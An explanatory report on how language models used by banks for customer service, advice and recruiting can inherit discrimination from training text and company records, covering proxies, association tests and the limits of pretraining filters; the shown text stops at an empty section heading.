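# Inherited discrimination in language models used by banks for customer service, assistants and recruiting

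## Where banks use language models, and what it means for one to discriminate

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of human writing to predict the next word. It answers a typed question by composing the reply piece by piece. ChatGPT is the best-known product of this kind. Banks use language models, and other software called AI, to answer customers, to advise customers or the staff who serve them, and to sort job applicants. Because the models learned from human writing, they also picked up some of people's assumptions about women, immigrants or speakers of a dialect. A bank that uses one may therefore treat people differently without anyone at the bank intending to.

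### What banks run today

Customer service is the oldest of the three uses and probably the largest. The European Banking Authority's *Special topic* on artificial intelligence reports that EU banks use AI most often for customer support and for profiling clients and transactions. Computer Weekly reported that 69% of the large finance firms in a Finastra survey of more than 1,500 executives were running or piloting customer service assistants. Finastra sells software, and its figure doesn't separate pilots from finished products. Official British figures are older. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75% of firms used AI, but foundation models, the large general-purpose kind that includes language models, made up only 17% of the uses. Tom Whittaker, of the law firm Burges Salmon, expects the results of the 2026 survey by the end of the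 year.

The gap between those two British figures matters because much of what banks call AI is not a language model in the modern sense. One example is Erica, the assistant in Bank of America's app, which helps more than 24.2 million clients and has nearly 200 million interactions with them a quarter, according to figures the bank updated in October 2026. In American Banker's *How Bank of America's Erica does the work of 11,000 people*, the bank's executives said they had deliberately kept large language models out of it. Erica matches a customer's short message to one of more than 700 "intents", answers or workflows that staff prepared in advance. Hari Gopalkrishnan, the bank's technology chief, said that being wrong 2% of the time was too often for a bank. This may change, since the bank rebuilt Erica's underlying platform in 2025 to suit newer models (Fortune, 2026).

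A system like that cannot make up an insulting sentence, because people wrote its answers, but it can still misread a customer whose phrasing its designers did not anticipate.

The British bank NatWest has gone further. Its assistant, Cora, handled 12.9 million retail conversations in 2025. During the year, the number of "customer journeys" in Cora that use generative AI, which composes new text, rose from four to 21, according to NatWest Group's *Succeeding with customers through tech, data and AI*. The bank does not say how many of the conversations those 21 journeys account for. Early in 2026, NatWest Group said that 25,000 customers would have a new assistant inside Cora by the end of March. It runs on OpenAI's models and answers questions about a customer's recent spending.

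That already overlaps with the second use, advice. American Banker found that US banks with language-model assistants were not yet offering them to customers because they feared errors. By June 2026, Citigroup was rolling out a conversational avatar that tells wealth clients what they might do with a maturing certificate of deposit or a child's college fund, as Short (2026) reported in *Banks lay groundwork for mass workforce cuts as AI takes hold*.

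Loans are the exception. Analysts at the research firm Javelin asked chatbots at many of the world's top banks which loans they offered, at what rate, and who was eligible. In almost every case the bots could not answer, the analyst Dylan Lerner told Grant (2026), in *When It Comes to Chatbots, Banks Are Falling Behind Fintechs*. Newer financial technology companies are more willing to let assistants handle loans. The home lender Better, for example, has a voice assistant that takes people through a mortgage application. Bank customers can also ask a general chatbot. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, cite surveys in which around half of US and UK adults report using language models for financial guidance. NatWest now has a service inside ChatGPT for exploring mortgages.

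Bank employees use other assistants that customers never see. More than 18,000 customer service representatives at Bank of America (2026) use EricaAssist, which has used generative AI since July to summarise why a client is calling and recommend next steps. Short reported that generative AI summarised more than 8 million customer calls at Barclays in the program's first few months.

The third use is recruiting. Most major Wall Street banks, including Goldman Sachs, use the screening platform HireVue, whose AI shrinks the pool of candidates in the first round, according to The Star's *Wall Street wants everyone using AI except job applicants* (2025). In China, a graduate who had applied to Ping An Bank told 石 (2026) in March 2026, for *AI面试官登场 银行正经历一场“人机协同”数智化深潜*, that the AI interview lasted about half an hour. The questions were fairly basic, with 15 seconds to think before each, and the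 system recorded answers, facial expressions and movements. *多家银行启用AI面试官开展校招初筛* (人民网, 2026) reported that by September several Chinese banks had made an AI interview the first hurdle in their autumn graduate hiring. This evidence conflicts a little with the view of Tom Lakin of the recruitment firm Robert Walters, who told Short that banks were unlikely to let AI run screening interviews because the risks were too great, though he may be right about some other banks.

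Some tools work from the written application instead. BNY and Morgan Stanley are clients of Eightfold AI, whose software rates how well an applicant matches a job, as American Banker reported in *Lawsuit calls out AI hiring practices that many banks use*. Two applicants are suing Eightfold, and one of their lawyers describes the system as a large language model that makes predictions about people. Across all sectors, not just banking, only one application in 20 reaches an interview, and AI filtering rejects the vast majority, according to The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026).

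### Talking and deciding

The harm an error can do depends on how a system's output is used. When Cora tells a customer how much they spent on groceries last month, no loan depends on the answer. A hiring tool's low score influences a decision, and the applicant may lose a job because of it. An error in that score does more damage than one in Cora's answer and is harder for the person affected to notice.

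Most vendors and banks say that their systems stay on the safe side of this line because a human has the last word. Bank of America describes EricaAssist as supporting its employees' decisions, and Eightfold's spokesman told American Banker that its model "does not reject an applicant". Both statements may be accurate and still settle less than they seem to. EricaAssist delivers its guidance in under three seconds, in the middle of a live call, and cuts nearly a minute from the average conversation. An employee in that position has every reason to take the suggestion. With Eightfold, the plaintiffs allege that low-ranked candidates dropped out before a human being ever saw their applications, according to the National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026). A recruiter who has a thousand applications and reads the top fifty has let the score decide about the other 950, even if no software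 ever issued a rejection. (The suit is about disclosure and consumer reports. It does not claim that the algorithm was biased.)

So a human's final approval is weak evidence that a system only talks rather than making decisions. Better evidence is how often the human departs from the system's recommendations, which a bank can count.

Advice is an awkward in-between case. An avatar that suggests a cautious portfolio to one client and a riskier one to another hasn't made the decision for either of them, but if both follow its suggestions, they will retire with different amounts of money.

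### From web text to a bank's product

Banks rarely build language models from scratch. The models their customers use go through several stages of development, and different companies control those stages.

Pretraining comes first, and the model's developer, such as OpenAI, controls it. The developer gathers an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. The model predicts the next word of a passage, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct word slightly more likely. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model has learned grammar, facts and other patterns, including stereotyped associations, which are statistical links between a social group and a trait, a job or an outcome. The result, called a base model, can continue a text but does not reliably do what a user asks.

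The developer then makes the model usable through post-training. It shows the model examples of good answers, collects ratings of the model's own attempts, and adjusts the model towards the answers that rated well. Post-training makes a model follow instructions and, usually, decline to insult people. Many papers call this stage alignment.

A bank that buys access to a finished model normally takes no part in either stage. It cannot read the training text or remove anything from it, and it did not write the rating instructions. One partial exception is NatWest, whose research office is working on the bank's own small language models, which would give it more control over what goes into them.

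There is often a software vendor between the developer and the bank. When NatWest first added generative AI to Cora, IBM supplied the platform (IBM, 2023). Vendors play a larger part in recruiting. Eightfold trains its own model, and its spokesman says the employer's role is to define the job requirements that the model scores people against. The Bank of England found that a third of AI uses at British financial firms came from third parties. The law firm Linklaters points out in *AI in financial services survey results shine light on third party risks* that this reliance affects how well firms understand the AI they use.

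The rest belongs to the bank. The bank, or a vendor on its behalf, writes standing instructions that go to the model with every customer message, such as "be polite", "discuss only our products" and "do not quote loan rates". The bank also supplies documents. According to Bank of America's *BofA's New GenAI Assistant Transforms Global Payments Solutions* (2025), its assistant for payments staff draws on more than 3,200 internal product guides, term sheets and other papers. Commonly, software searches the documents for relevant passages and sends them to the model with the question. This doesn't change the model itself, but if the bank's old guidance notes describe freelancers as a nuisance, the model's answers may too.

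Guardrails come last. They are separate models or rules that check what goes into the system and what comes out, and block some of it. The bank or its vendor sets them. Evident's *It's not the AI, stupid* describes a similar check in Capital One's tool for summarising calls, where a second model reviews the first one's list of facts for accuracy. Such a check is good at catching a wrong account number, but it will not detect that summaries of calls from one group of customers are consistently a little less sympathetic, because no single summary contains an error.

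A bank therefore has to judge most of its models from outside, by sending inputs and comparing outputs. This is harder with language models than with the older technology. Steven Ramirez, a consultant, told American Banker that a system like Erica gives nearly the same result every time, whereas a language model asked the same question five times may give five different answers. The bank therefore can't conclude much from a single odd reply.

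### Three kinds of harm

The most obvious harm is that someone does not get a loan or a job. *Bias and Discrimination*, part of a risk guide from the Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS), gives a hypothetical example in which a language model summarises borrowers' applications for the staff who approve loans. Because the model learned from biased documents, it keeps recommending rejection for single parents.

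A model can also describe a group in a demeaning way. Suppose a bank's marketing team asks its assistant for a sketch of a typical customer in an immigrant neighbourhood, and it describes someone who is bad with money and likely to default. The insult is a harm even before anyone is denied a loan, and staff who read enough such sketches may start to act on them.

A system can also cause quality-of-service harm, which means it works less well for some groups of people than for others. FINOS gives the example of a support chatbot whose replies are less helpful to customers who write in non-standard English. Every customer can use the same bot, but some leave without an answer. This is the easiest of these harms to miss because customers don't see the replies other people get.

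### Treatment, impact and the postcode problem

Lawyers in the United States divide discrimination differently, into two categories based on how it comes about. Both concern protected characteristics, which are traits such as race, sex or age that the law restricts as grounds for unequal treatment.

Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic. A hiring tool would do this if it scored a CV lower because the applicant was a woman.

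Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. For example, a rule against applicants with a two-year gap in employment would exclude more women than men wherever women take more leave to raise children, so the employer would need a good reason for it.

Leaving race and sex out of the input helps less than one might hope, partly because the information tends to come in anyway through cues. A cue is any part of an input that signals a person's group, such as a name, a dialect, a pronoun or a plain statement. Customers constantly supply cues without thinking about it. Choukhmane and colleagues tested explicit statements by adding sentences like "I am a man" to otherwise identical requests for financial advice to see whether the advice would change.

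The second reason is proxies. A proxy is a feature that is not a protected characteristic but correlates with one. The standard example in banking is the postcode. Suppose a town has two districts, North and South. A bank receives 1,000 loan applications from group A, of which 800 come from North, and 1,000 from group B, of which 800 come from South. In the past the bank approved 70% of applications from North and 50% from South, partly out of old prejudice about who lived there. A model trained on those records is given only the postcode, not the applicant's group, and it reproduces the two rates.

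Group A now gets 560 approvals in North and 100 in South, an overall rate of 66%. Group B gets 140 in North and 400 in South, or 54%. The gap is 12 percentage points, even though the data did not include race. Within each district the two groups are approved at the same rate, so a check for disparate treatment that changed only the applicant's race would detect no problem. Whether the gap amounts to unlawful disparate impact depends on whether the bank can justify using the postcode, for instance by showing that it predicts repayment.

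Language models make this harder because they read free text, which is full of proxies such as a school, a sports club, a former employer or a turn of phrase. Eightfold offers its clients a masking tool that hides details such as an applicant's name or gender from recruiters. Masking is worth doing because it removes some strong cues from the recruiter's view, but the school and the sports club remain visible. A bank that goes further and keeps no record of anyone's group cannot calculate the 66% and the 54%, so it will not know that it has a gap.

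## How a model picks up stereotypes from text

A language model learns stereotypes the same way it learns grammar, by matching how often words follow one another in its training text. A bank that buys a finished model gets both, and can add more stereotypes by training the model further on its own records.

### Learning from frequencies

Suppose the training text contains 10,000 sentences that mention an engineer and then use a pronoun for the engineer. The pronoun is "he" in 8,000 of them and "she" in 2,000. At the start of training, the model gives each pronoun a probability of 0.5 as the next word.

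After each sentence, the training program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that really came next. If p is the probability of "he", the average penalty over the 10,000 sentences is

−0.8 × ln(p) − 0.2 × ln(1 − p)

This is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and falls to its minimum, 0.50, at p = 0.8. At p = 0.95 it rises to 0.64, because the model gave the wrong answer a very high probability 2,000 times.

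The training program moves p to 0.8 in small steps. Each "he" sentence pushes the model towards "he" by an amount proportional to 1 − p, and each "she" sentence pushes it back by an amount proportional to p. At p = 0.5, the pushes towards "he" add up to 4,000 and the pushes back to 1,000, so p rises. At p = 0.8, the pushes in each direction add up to 1,600, so p stops changing.

The reason "he" was more common in the text doesn't affect pretraining. If a developer held the model's probability for "he" at 0.5, the model would become worse at predicting this text, and pretraining measures only how well it predicts.

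The 80/20 split can also become more extreme when the model writes. Software that always picks the likeliest word will write "he" for every engineer. Software that draws words at random, in proportion to their probabilities, keeps the split. Many products fall between the two, using a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the model writes "he" 94% of the time.

Real pretraining involves a huge number of such contexts at once, so researchers study it through checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, examined more than 780 of them. They used pairs of sentences that differ by one word, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent, and recorded which sentence the model gave a higher probability. In the smallest version of OLMo 2, an open model,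 most of the preference for stereotyped sentences appeared in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was also learning basic language skills.

They also counted how often the relevant words occurred together in samples of the training text. From about the 2,000th training step, the more strongly the text favoured the stereotyped version of a pair, the more the model tended to favour it too. This is only a correlation, and the models were far smaller than the ones banks buy, but it is what one would expect from the engineer example.

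Chance also affects which stereotypes a model learns. Yahia and colleagues compared ten models trained on the same text from different random starting points. Their overall scores were within four percentage points of each other, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by as much as 19 points. Some of that difference may be measurement noise. Still, nobody could work out exactly which stereotypes a model has learned from its training text alone, even by reading all of it.

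### Word vectors and the association test

A model turns every word into a vector, a list of numbers, rather than keeping a separate tally for each word. The vector works like a position on a map with hundreds of dimensions. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, so "loan" ends up near "mortgage". The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated.

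If "engineer" often appears near "he" and "his", its vector moves towards the male words. "Technician" appears in similar sentences to "engineer", so its vector moves that way too, even if the text rarely mentions a technician's sex. A stereotype can therefore spread to a word even when the text contains little direct evidence for it.

Before modern language models, programmers used tables of word vectors on their own, which made the vectors easy to examine. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) showed in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* that vectors from ordinary web text contain associations that psychologists had already measured in people. The psychologists had used the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words by pressing keys and respond faster when two categories seem to them to belong together. The paper's Word Embedding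 Association Test replaces reaction time with the cosine similarity between vectors.

The test starts with a word w and two sets of attribute words, A and B, for instance pleasant and unpleasant words:

s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

If a first name had an average cosine of 0.20 with the pleasant words and 0.12 with the unpleasant ones (invented figures), its s would be 0.08. The test then compares two sets of target words, X and Y, such as the first names typical of two ethnic groups. The effect size is

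d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

A d of 0 means no difference, and the largest possible value is 2. To check that a result isn't due to chance, the researcher repeatedly reassigns the names to X and Y at random and counts how often the difference is as large as the real one.

In a longer draft from the year before, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) first tried the test on something harmless. They used a public set of vectors computed from 840 billion words of web text. Flower names were closer to pleasant words than insect names were (d = 1.50). European American first names were also closer to pleasant words than African American first names were (d = 1.41).

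"Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases" reports how closely a model trained on web text associated different words. One test used names from a field experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés to American employers, changing only the applicant's name, and found that European American names drew 50% more interview offers. In the model, the European American names were closer to pleasant words than the African American names were, with an effect size (d) of 1.50, or 1.28 with a shorter list of pleasant and unpleasant words. Men's names were closer to career words and women's names to family words (d = 1.81). Across 50 occupations, how close a job title was to female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in that job in US labour statistics.

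The exact effect sizes may be unreliable. The "subjects" of the test are words, so a d of 1.41 can't be compared with the 1.17 that psychologists found in people. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias. The direction of the results is more reliable, since the same tests also gave significant effects on a different set of vectors, from Google News.

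### Where the patterns come from

The occupation and name results are numerically similar, but they probably have different causes. Most American nurses are women, so a model that associates nursing with women has picked up a real gender difference in that occupation.

Other associations come from what people wrongly believe. In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) partly separated the two kinds. For a list of occupations, they had both the real share of women and online workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each job seemed. Taken separately, both predicted how close the job's vector was to female words. When both were in one regression, the stereotype ratings still predicted this closeness, but the real shares no longer did to a statistically detectable degree. So the vectors followed what people think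 about jobs more closely than who does them. Writers can contribute to this without saying that women make bad engineers, for example by mentioning an engineer's sex only when she is a woman, or by calling a female manager bossy where they would call a man firm.

A third cause is that some groups are written about less than others. Fewer than 18% of Wikipedia's biographies are of women, according to research cited in *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024). The researchers sampled up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations from Dolma, the training text of the first OLMo model, and counted male and female words in sentences that mentioned the job. Only 28 of the 220 occupations leaned female, and most had a smaller share of women in the text than in US labour statistics. A model trained on such text would learn to associate professionals with men even if every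 sentence were true and polite.

Who wrote the training text also matters. Leaving out text from the discussion site Reddit moves a model's gender scores closer to neutral on both benchmarks that Yahia and colleagues used, but its race scores move in opposite directions on the two. The date of the text matters too, because a model trained on a century of books learns from writers across that whole period. Garg and colleagues also compared nine existing sets of vectors, each based on text from one decade of the twentieth century. In American text from 1910, the adjectives closest to women included "charming", "placid" and "delicate", while by 1990 they included "maternal" and "caring".

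A single association can have several of these causes. The test that found an effect size of 1.41 for first names used a list of unpleasant words that includes "poverty" and "jail" as well as "filth" and "stink". African American names might be close to those words because of contempt, because of real differences in income and imprisonment, or because newspapers report some people's crimes more than others'. The test cannot distinguish between these causes, and deleting hateful text would probably leave the others in place.

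### A company's own records

Stereotypes can enter a model through web text or through a company's own past decisions. The best-known case of the second is Amazon's recruiting tool. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) reported the story for Reuters, based on accounts from five people familiar with the project.

From 2014, a team at Amazon built programs to score job applicants from one to five stars. It made 500 models for different jobs and locations and taught them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past applicants' résumés. The team trained them on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the scores for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The tool marked down résumés that included the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and it marked down graduates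 of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to common programming skills and favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to these terms, but according to Dastin's sources, the programs could still sort people unfairly in other ways. For example, the verb "executed" works as a proxy for an applicant's sex, but nobody would think to put it on a list of words that reveal sex.

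Amazon's hiring tool discriminated against women, but it also recommended unqualified people almost at random, and executives lost hope in it. Accounts of the case often attribute the project's end to sexism alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The models were much simpler than today's language models, so the case is weak evidence of how biased a current product is. The training method is still relevant, however. Goodman's *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* argues that a tool that looks for résumés resembling the old ones is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce.

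A bank tunes a language model by training it further on a smaller collection of the bank's own examples. The arithmetic is the same as with the engineers, except that the frequencies now come from the bank's employees. If recruiters advanced 45% of applicants without a career gap and 30% of equally good applicants with one, the best predictor of their decisions reproduces both rates.

Past chats are risky training data because staff may have given some customers worse answers than others. Suppose staff typically wrote four helpful sentences to customers with polished English and two curt ones to customers whose English had mistakes. A model that learns to reproduce those replies will be curt with the second group every time, whereas at least some of the staff were patient.

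If loan officers tended to write "vague about income" in credit notes about immigrants, a model trained on those notes learns to associate the phrase with the cues that prompted it. The bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so its records contain few of the cases that would prove an officer wrong.

Unlike the pretraining data, these records belong to the bank, so it can read them. If it knows who belongs to which group, it can compare approval rates, reply lengths or the wording of notes across groups before training on them.

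### Models trained on financial text

Some developers have already tuned models on financial writing. Hadj Kacem, Khanfir and Papadakis (2026), in *Towards a more efficient bias detection in financial language models*, tested five of them in early 2026. All five can label a sentence of financial news as positive, negative or neutral. FinMA and FinGPT are generative models with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), built on Llama 2, now an old model. The other three are small classifiers that can only assign labels.

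The researchers took 16,969 real sentences and used a program to change words that signal gender, race or a physical or mental condition, for example replacing "he" with "she" or "man" with "autistic man". Some versions changed one characteristic and others changed two at once. This gave 125,161 pairs, each with an original sentence and an altered one. They counted a pair as showing bias if its two sentences got different labels.

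| Model | Parameters | Label changed, one characteristic swapped | Label changed, two swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinGPT | 7 billion | 6.05% | 5.97% |
| FinMA | 7 billion | 3.99% | 3.23% |
| FinBERT | 110 million | 0.58% | 0.75% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 44 million | 0.60% | 0.75% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 82 million | 0.60% | 0.75% |

The highest rate was FinMA's 9.23%, for swaps about physical or mental condition. Swapping two characteristics at once also exposed new cases. For every model except FinMA, around 30% of the double swaps that changed the label involved single swaps that had not changed it. A model that is cheaper to run could help to test a more expensive one. When the pairs were ranked by how far each swap moved DistilRoBERTa's probabilities, the top 20% contained 73% of FinMA's changed labels. This method did not work for FinGPT.

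Hadj Kacem and colleagues take the table as a reason to prefer small classifiers. That may be right for labelling news, but the figures don't support much more than that. The rates count label changes in either direction, so they do not show that any model treated one group worse than another. Some swaps also change the meaning of the sentence, such as "CEO" for "Assistant" and "American" for "Chinese", and an analyst might reasonably read the same news differently about a Chinese company. DeBERTa-v3 and DistilRoBERTa have identical rates in every category and changed their labels on exactly the same pairs, which is strange for two different models and may be a mistake.

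The study also compared finance models only with one another, so it can't show whether financial text made them more or less biased than general models. It measured changes in how models label headlines and involved no customers, so it leaves open whether such changes would lead to a refused loan.

### Is it bias if the numbers are right?

Some people would say that many of the associations a model picks up from text aren't bias. If 80% of engineers are men, a model that predicts "he" more often than "she" for an engineer is more accurate than one that predicts both equally often.

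For some uses this is a good argument. Caliskan and colleagues themselves describe some of the associations they found as "veridical", or factually accurate. An economist at a bank who asks an assistant what share of nurses are women wants the real figure, and removing that association would make the assistant less useful. In Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, Narayanan argues that developers should have an explicit way of deciding which associations a system may act on, rather than try to sanitise the language.

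However, the defence is mostly false as a description of real models. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) compared the fictional workers that several models invented for 41 occupations with US labour statistics. The models produced too few women in jobs that men dominate and too many in jobs that women dominate. In the median occupation, where 36% of real workers are women, the models' share of women was 6.1 percentage points too low. Models exaggerate even more when they link genders to places. Men make up about a third of the residents of American nursing homes, but the models in *SPAGBias* (2026) gave men an average probability of 2.2% there. Women make up 27% to 37% of the world's industrial workforce, but the models gave them a probability of 4.3% in factories and industrial parks.

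A model can also err by making workers women too often. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had OLMo 3 write short life stories about workers of unspecified sex. In nearly all of 84 occupations, the base model made the worker a woman more often than labour statistics would suggest. The first OLMo base model, which Thaler and colleagues tested with different prompts, had leaned towards men even more than its training text did. The overall lean therefore reversed within one family of models, though neither model's output matched real frequencies. The order of the jobs did not reverse. Carpenters and mechanics were still the least likely to be women in OLMo 3's stories, and secretaries and nurses the most likely.

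Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, go further and argue that models add biases of their own. They cite experiments in which models came to prefer some invented social groups over others, although the researchers had made the candidates equally good. (Lehr owns shares in a company that works on removing bias from machine learning models.)

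Even a model that gets every frequency right could misjudge a person by using the wrong one. Suppose that out of 1,000 engineers, 800 are men and 200 are women, and that 90% of each group do the job well. Women then make up 20% of the good engineers, or 180 out of 900. A tool that scores applicants by how much they resemble the good engineers of the past will mark women down, since most of those engineers were men. But the bank needs to know how likely an applicant is to do the job well, and in this group that is 90% for women and men alike.

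The defence also fails when the applicant's file contains better evidence than the group average. If one group has defaulted more often only because its members earned less, an applicant's income already accounts for the difference, and marking her down for her group as well penalises her for other people's pay. The case is harder when a group difference remains after the bank has considered everything relevant in the file. Using the group would then make the predictions a little more accurate, and the reasons not to use it are legal and moral. The difference may also result from earlier unfair decisions, as with the postcodes.

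Sometimes a stereotype makes the model less accurate about a person. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025), researchers asked a model to identify people's occupations from their biographies, changing only the first names. The model tended to get the occupation wrong for pastors with strongly feminine names and dietitians with masculine names.

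## Filtering the training text, and why stereotypes survive it

Developers use rules or classifiers, called pretraining filters, to delete a great deal of web text before they train a model on the rest. These filters remove a lot of abuse and pornography, but they leave most stereotypes in place, because a model can learn a stereotype from thousands of polite sentences that developers have no reason to delete. Filters also delete harmless text by and about the groups they should protect.

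### How the filters work

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) reviews 55 technical reports on English language models and sorts the developers' filtering methods into eight types. Outside researchers can rebuild and test three of them: word blocklists, toxicity classifiers and quality filters.

A word blocklist deletes every document or sentence that contains a listed word, whatever the word means in context. The best-documented case is C4, a public collection of web pages from April 2019 that was used to train Google's T5 and other models. Its makers used a list originally made to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with and without this step. The list removed 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8%, but 21% of the text, presumably because a longer document is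 more likely to contain a listed word.

Blocklists flag some harmless text. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran two lists over web sentences that named people. One of the most frequent matches for a list of hate terms was "married to". The most frequent matches for the list used to filter C4 included "dick", and some of those were presumably the name Dick.

A toxicity classifier is a small model trained on comments that people labelled as abusive or harmless. It gives each sentence a probability of being toxic, and the developer deletes everything above a threshold such as 0.8. A lower threshold removes more abuse but also more innocent text. Classifiers also differ a lot in which sentences they flag. For example, profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences flagged by the classifier used for the Dolma collection.

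Quality filters do not look for abuse at all. They pick out text that resembles sources the developer trusts. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the one that OpenAI used for GPT-3, a model from 2020. They gave a simple classifier equal amounts of reference text (Wikipedia, books, and web pages popular on Reddit) and random web text, and it learned to tell the two apart by their words and short phrases. A document's score is

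score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Here each x measures how much the document uses a particular word or phrase, each w is the weight the classifier learned for it, and b is a constant. If the sum in the inner brackets is 2, the score is 0.88, and if it is −2, the score is 0.12. Words typical of Wikipedia get positive weights, and words typical of the rest of the web get negative ones. The developer doesn't set these weights by hand, so the filter can lower a document's score for reasons nobody intended. In a test on opinion pieces from school newspapers, articles that used words like "I" and "you" scored five percentage points lower than similar articles that didn't.

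A bank usually can't find out how its model's training text was filtered. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that developers used to publish their filtering code but have mostly stopped. The reports they read on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 did not mention filtering out harmful text, though the developers may still have done it.

### What filtering can remove

Filtering works on some of the things it targets. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Longpre and colleagues in which removing toxic text from the training data made models produce less unsafe text but somewhat lowered their scores on other tests. The models were also worse at recognising toxic text, which is a drawback if a bank wants its assistant to notice abusive messages.

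Filtering also removes some stereotypes when they appear alongside rude words. In *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers of African American English judged texts from C4 that seemed to be in that dialect. They found texts that reinforced stereotypes about the dialect's speakers more often in the version of C4 without the blocklist. They still judged that 24.5% of the texts in the filtered version did so, and many of these contained a blocklisted word with an altered spelling or a few asterisks. The exact figure is unreliable, because the three agreed on this question no more often than they would by chance.

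Developers can also filter out a subject to stop a model from learning a skill. Most filters delete whole documents or sentences. Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) is about filtering individual tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads. Stranisci and colleagues cite it for the point that removing medical text from pretraining would make a model worse at medicine.

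Associations are harder to filter out than topics. A classifier can recognise a sentence about treating warts as medical from that sentence alone. But "The engineer checked his drawings" is not sexist. The stereotype lies in the ratio of "his" to "her" across all the sentences about engineers, which a classifier that reads one sentence at a time cannot measure.

A token filter could get around this for a single association. For example, it could delete every pronoun that refers to an engineer, so that the model learns nothing about engineers' sex from those pronouns. But the developer would have to think of the association in advance, deal with first names and job titles like "chairman" as well, and then repeat the work for other occupations, such as nursing. The filter would also miss proxies such as the verb "executed" in the Amazon case.

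### Stereotypes in polite text

The engineer example shows how little an ordinary filter changes. The text had 8,000 sentences with "he" and 2,000 with "she", which gave "he" a probability of 0.80. Suppose 100 of the "she" sentences are hostile and say, for instance, that she only got the job because of her looks. A perfect toxicity filter deletes all 100 and nothing else. That leaves 8,000 sentences with "he" and 1,900 with "she", and the probability of "he" becomes

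8,000 / 9,900 = 0.81

So the filter has made the association slightly stronger. It still helped by removing the insults, which made up 5% of the sentences about female engineers. The trained model will be less likely to insult female engineers, but also slightly less likely to mention them. To bring the probability down to 0.50 by deletion alone, the developer would have to remove 6,100 of the sentences with "he", even though nothing is wrong with any of them.

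Real training text shows much the same pattern. Dolma's developers filtered the dataset with a toxicity classifier, and Thaler and colleagues found that few occupations leaned female in the filtered text.

Dodge and colleagues found a similar pattern for ethnic groups in the filtered version of C4. They gave 294,000 questions to a model built on T5, which had been trained on C4. A typical question described an Arab woman and a Jewish woman taking classes together and asked which one was a bad driver, although nothing in the question gave the answer. The model's answers were among the most favourable for "Jewish" and among the most unfavourable for "Arab". To see whether C4 could be the source, they counted the positive and negative words in its paragraphs that mentioned either group. Of these words, 73.2% were positive in paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish", compared with 65.7% in paragraphs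 that mentioned "Arab".

This is a correlation, and Dodge and colleagues say they have not shown that the text caused the answers. It is still good evidence that the uneven tone survives filtering. Part of that unevenness came from New York Times articles, which had a gap of 4.5 percentage points and which no developer would want to filter out. Articles from Al Jazeera had no gap. Much of the difference may come from news about wars, which a newspaper can report accurately and without rude words.

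Quality filters help even less. When Stranisci and Hardmeier rebuilt one with Wikipedia as its reference, it kept 85% of all sentences but more than 90% of those that a blocklist or toxicity classifier had flagged. A version based on web pages popular on Reddit kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. These filters score only how closely text resembles their reference text, so a well-written insult can score well. For the same reason, the filter that Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt gave similar scores to articles from reliable and unreliable news sites.

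It is harder to say how much outright harmful text the filters miss. Stranisci and colleagues took 257,210 sentences that had passed four filters and ran them through MD-Judge, a guardrail model, which flagged 2,948 for toxicity or for harmful descriptions of people. Many of these are probably false alarms, since human readers disagreed with most of the guardrail models' classifications in a smaller sample. The readers did think the filters had missed some harmful text. One wanted to remove an escort advertisement addressed to "a courteous, respectful man" because it sexualised women, though it contained no rude words and had passed all four filters.

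### Deleting the groups a filter should protect

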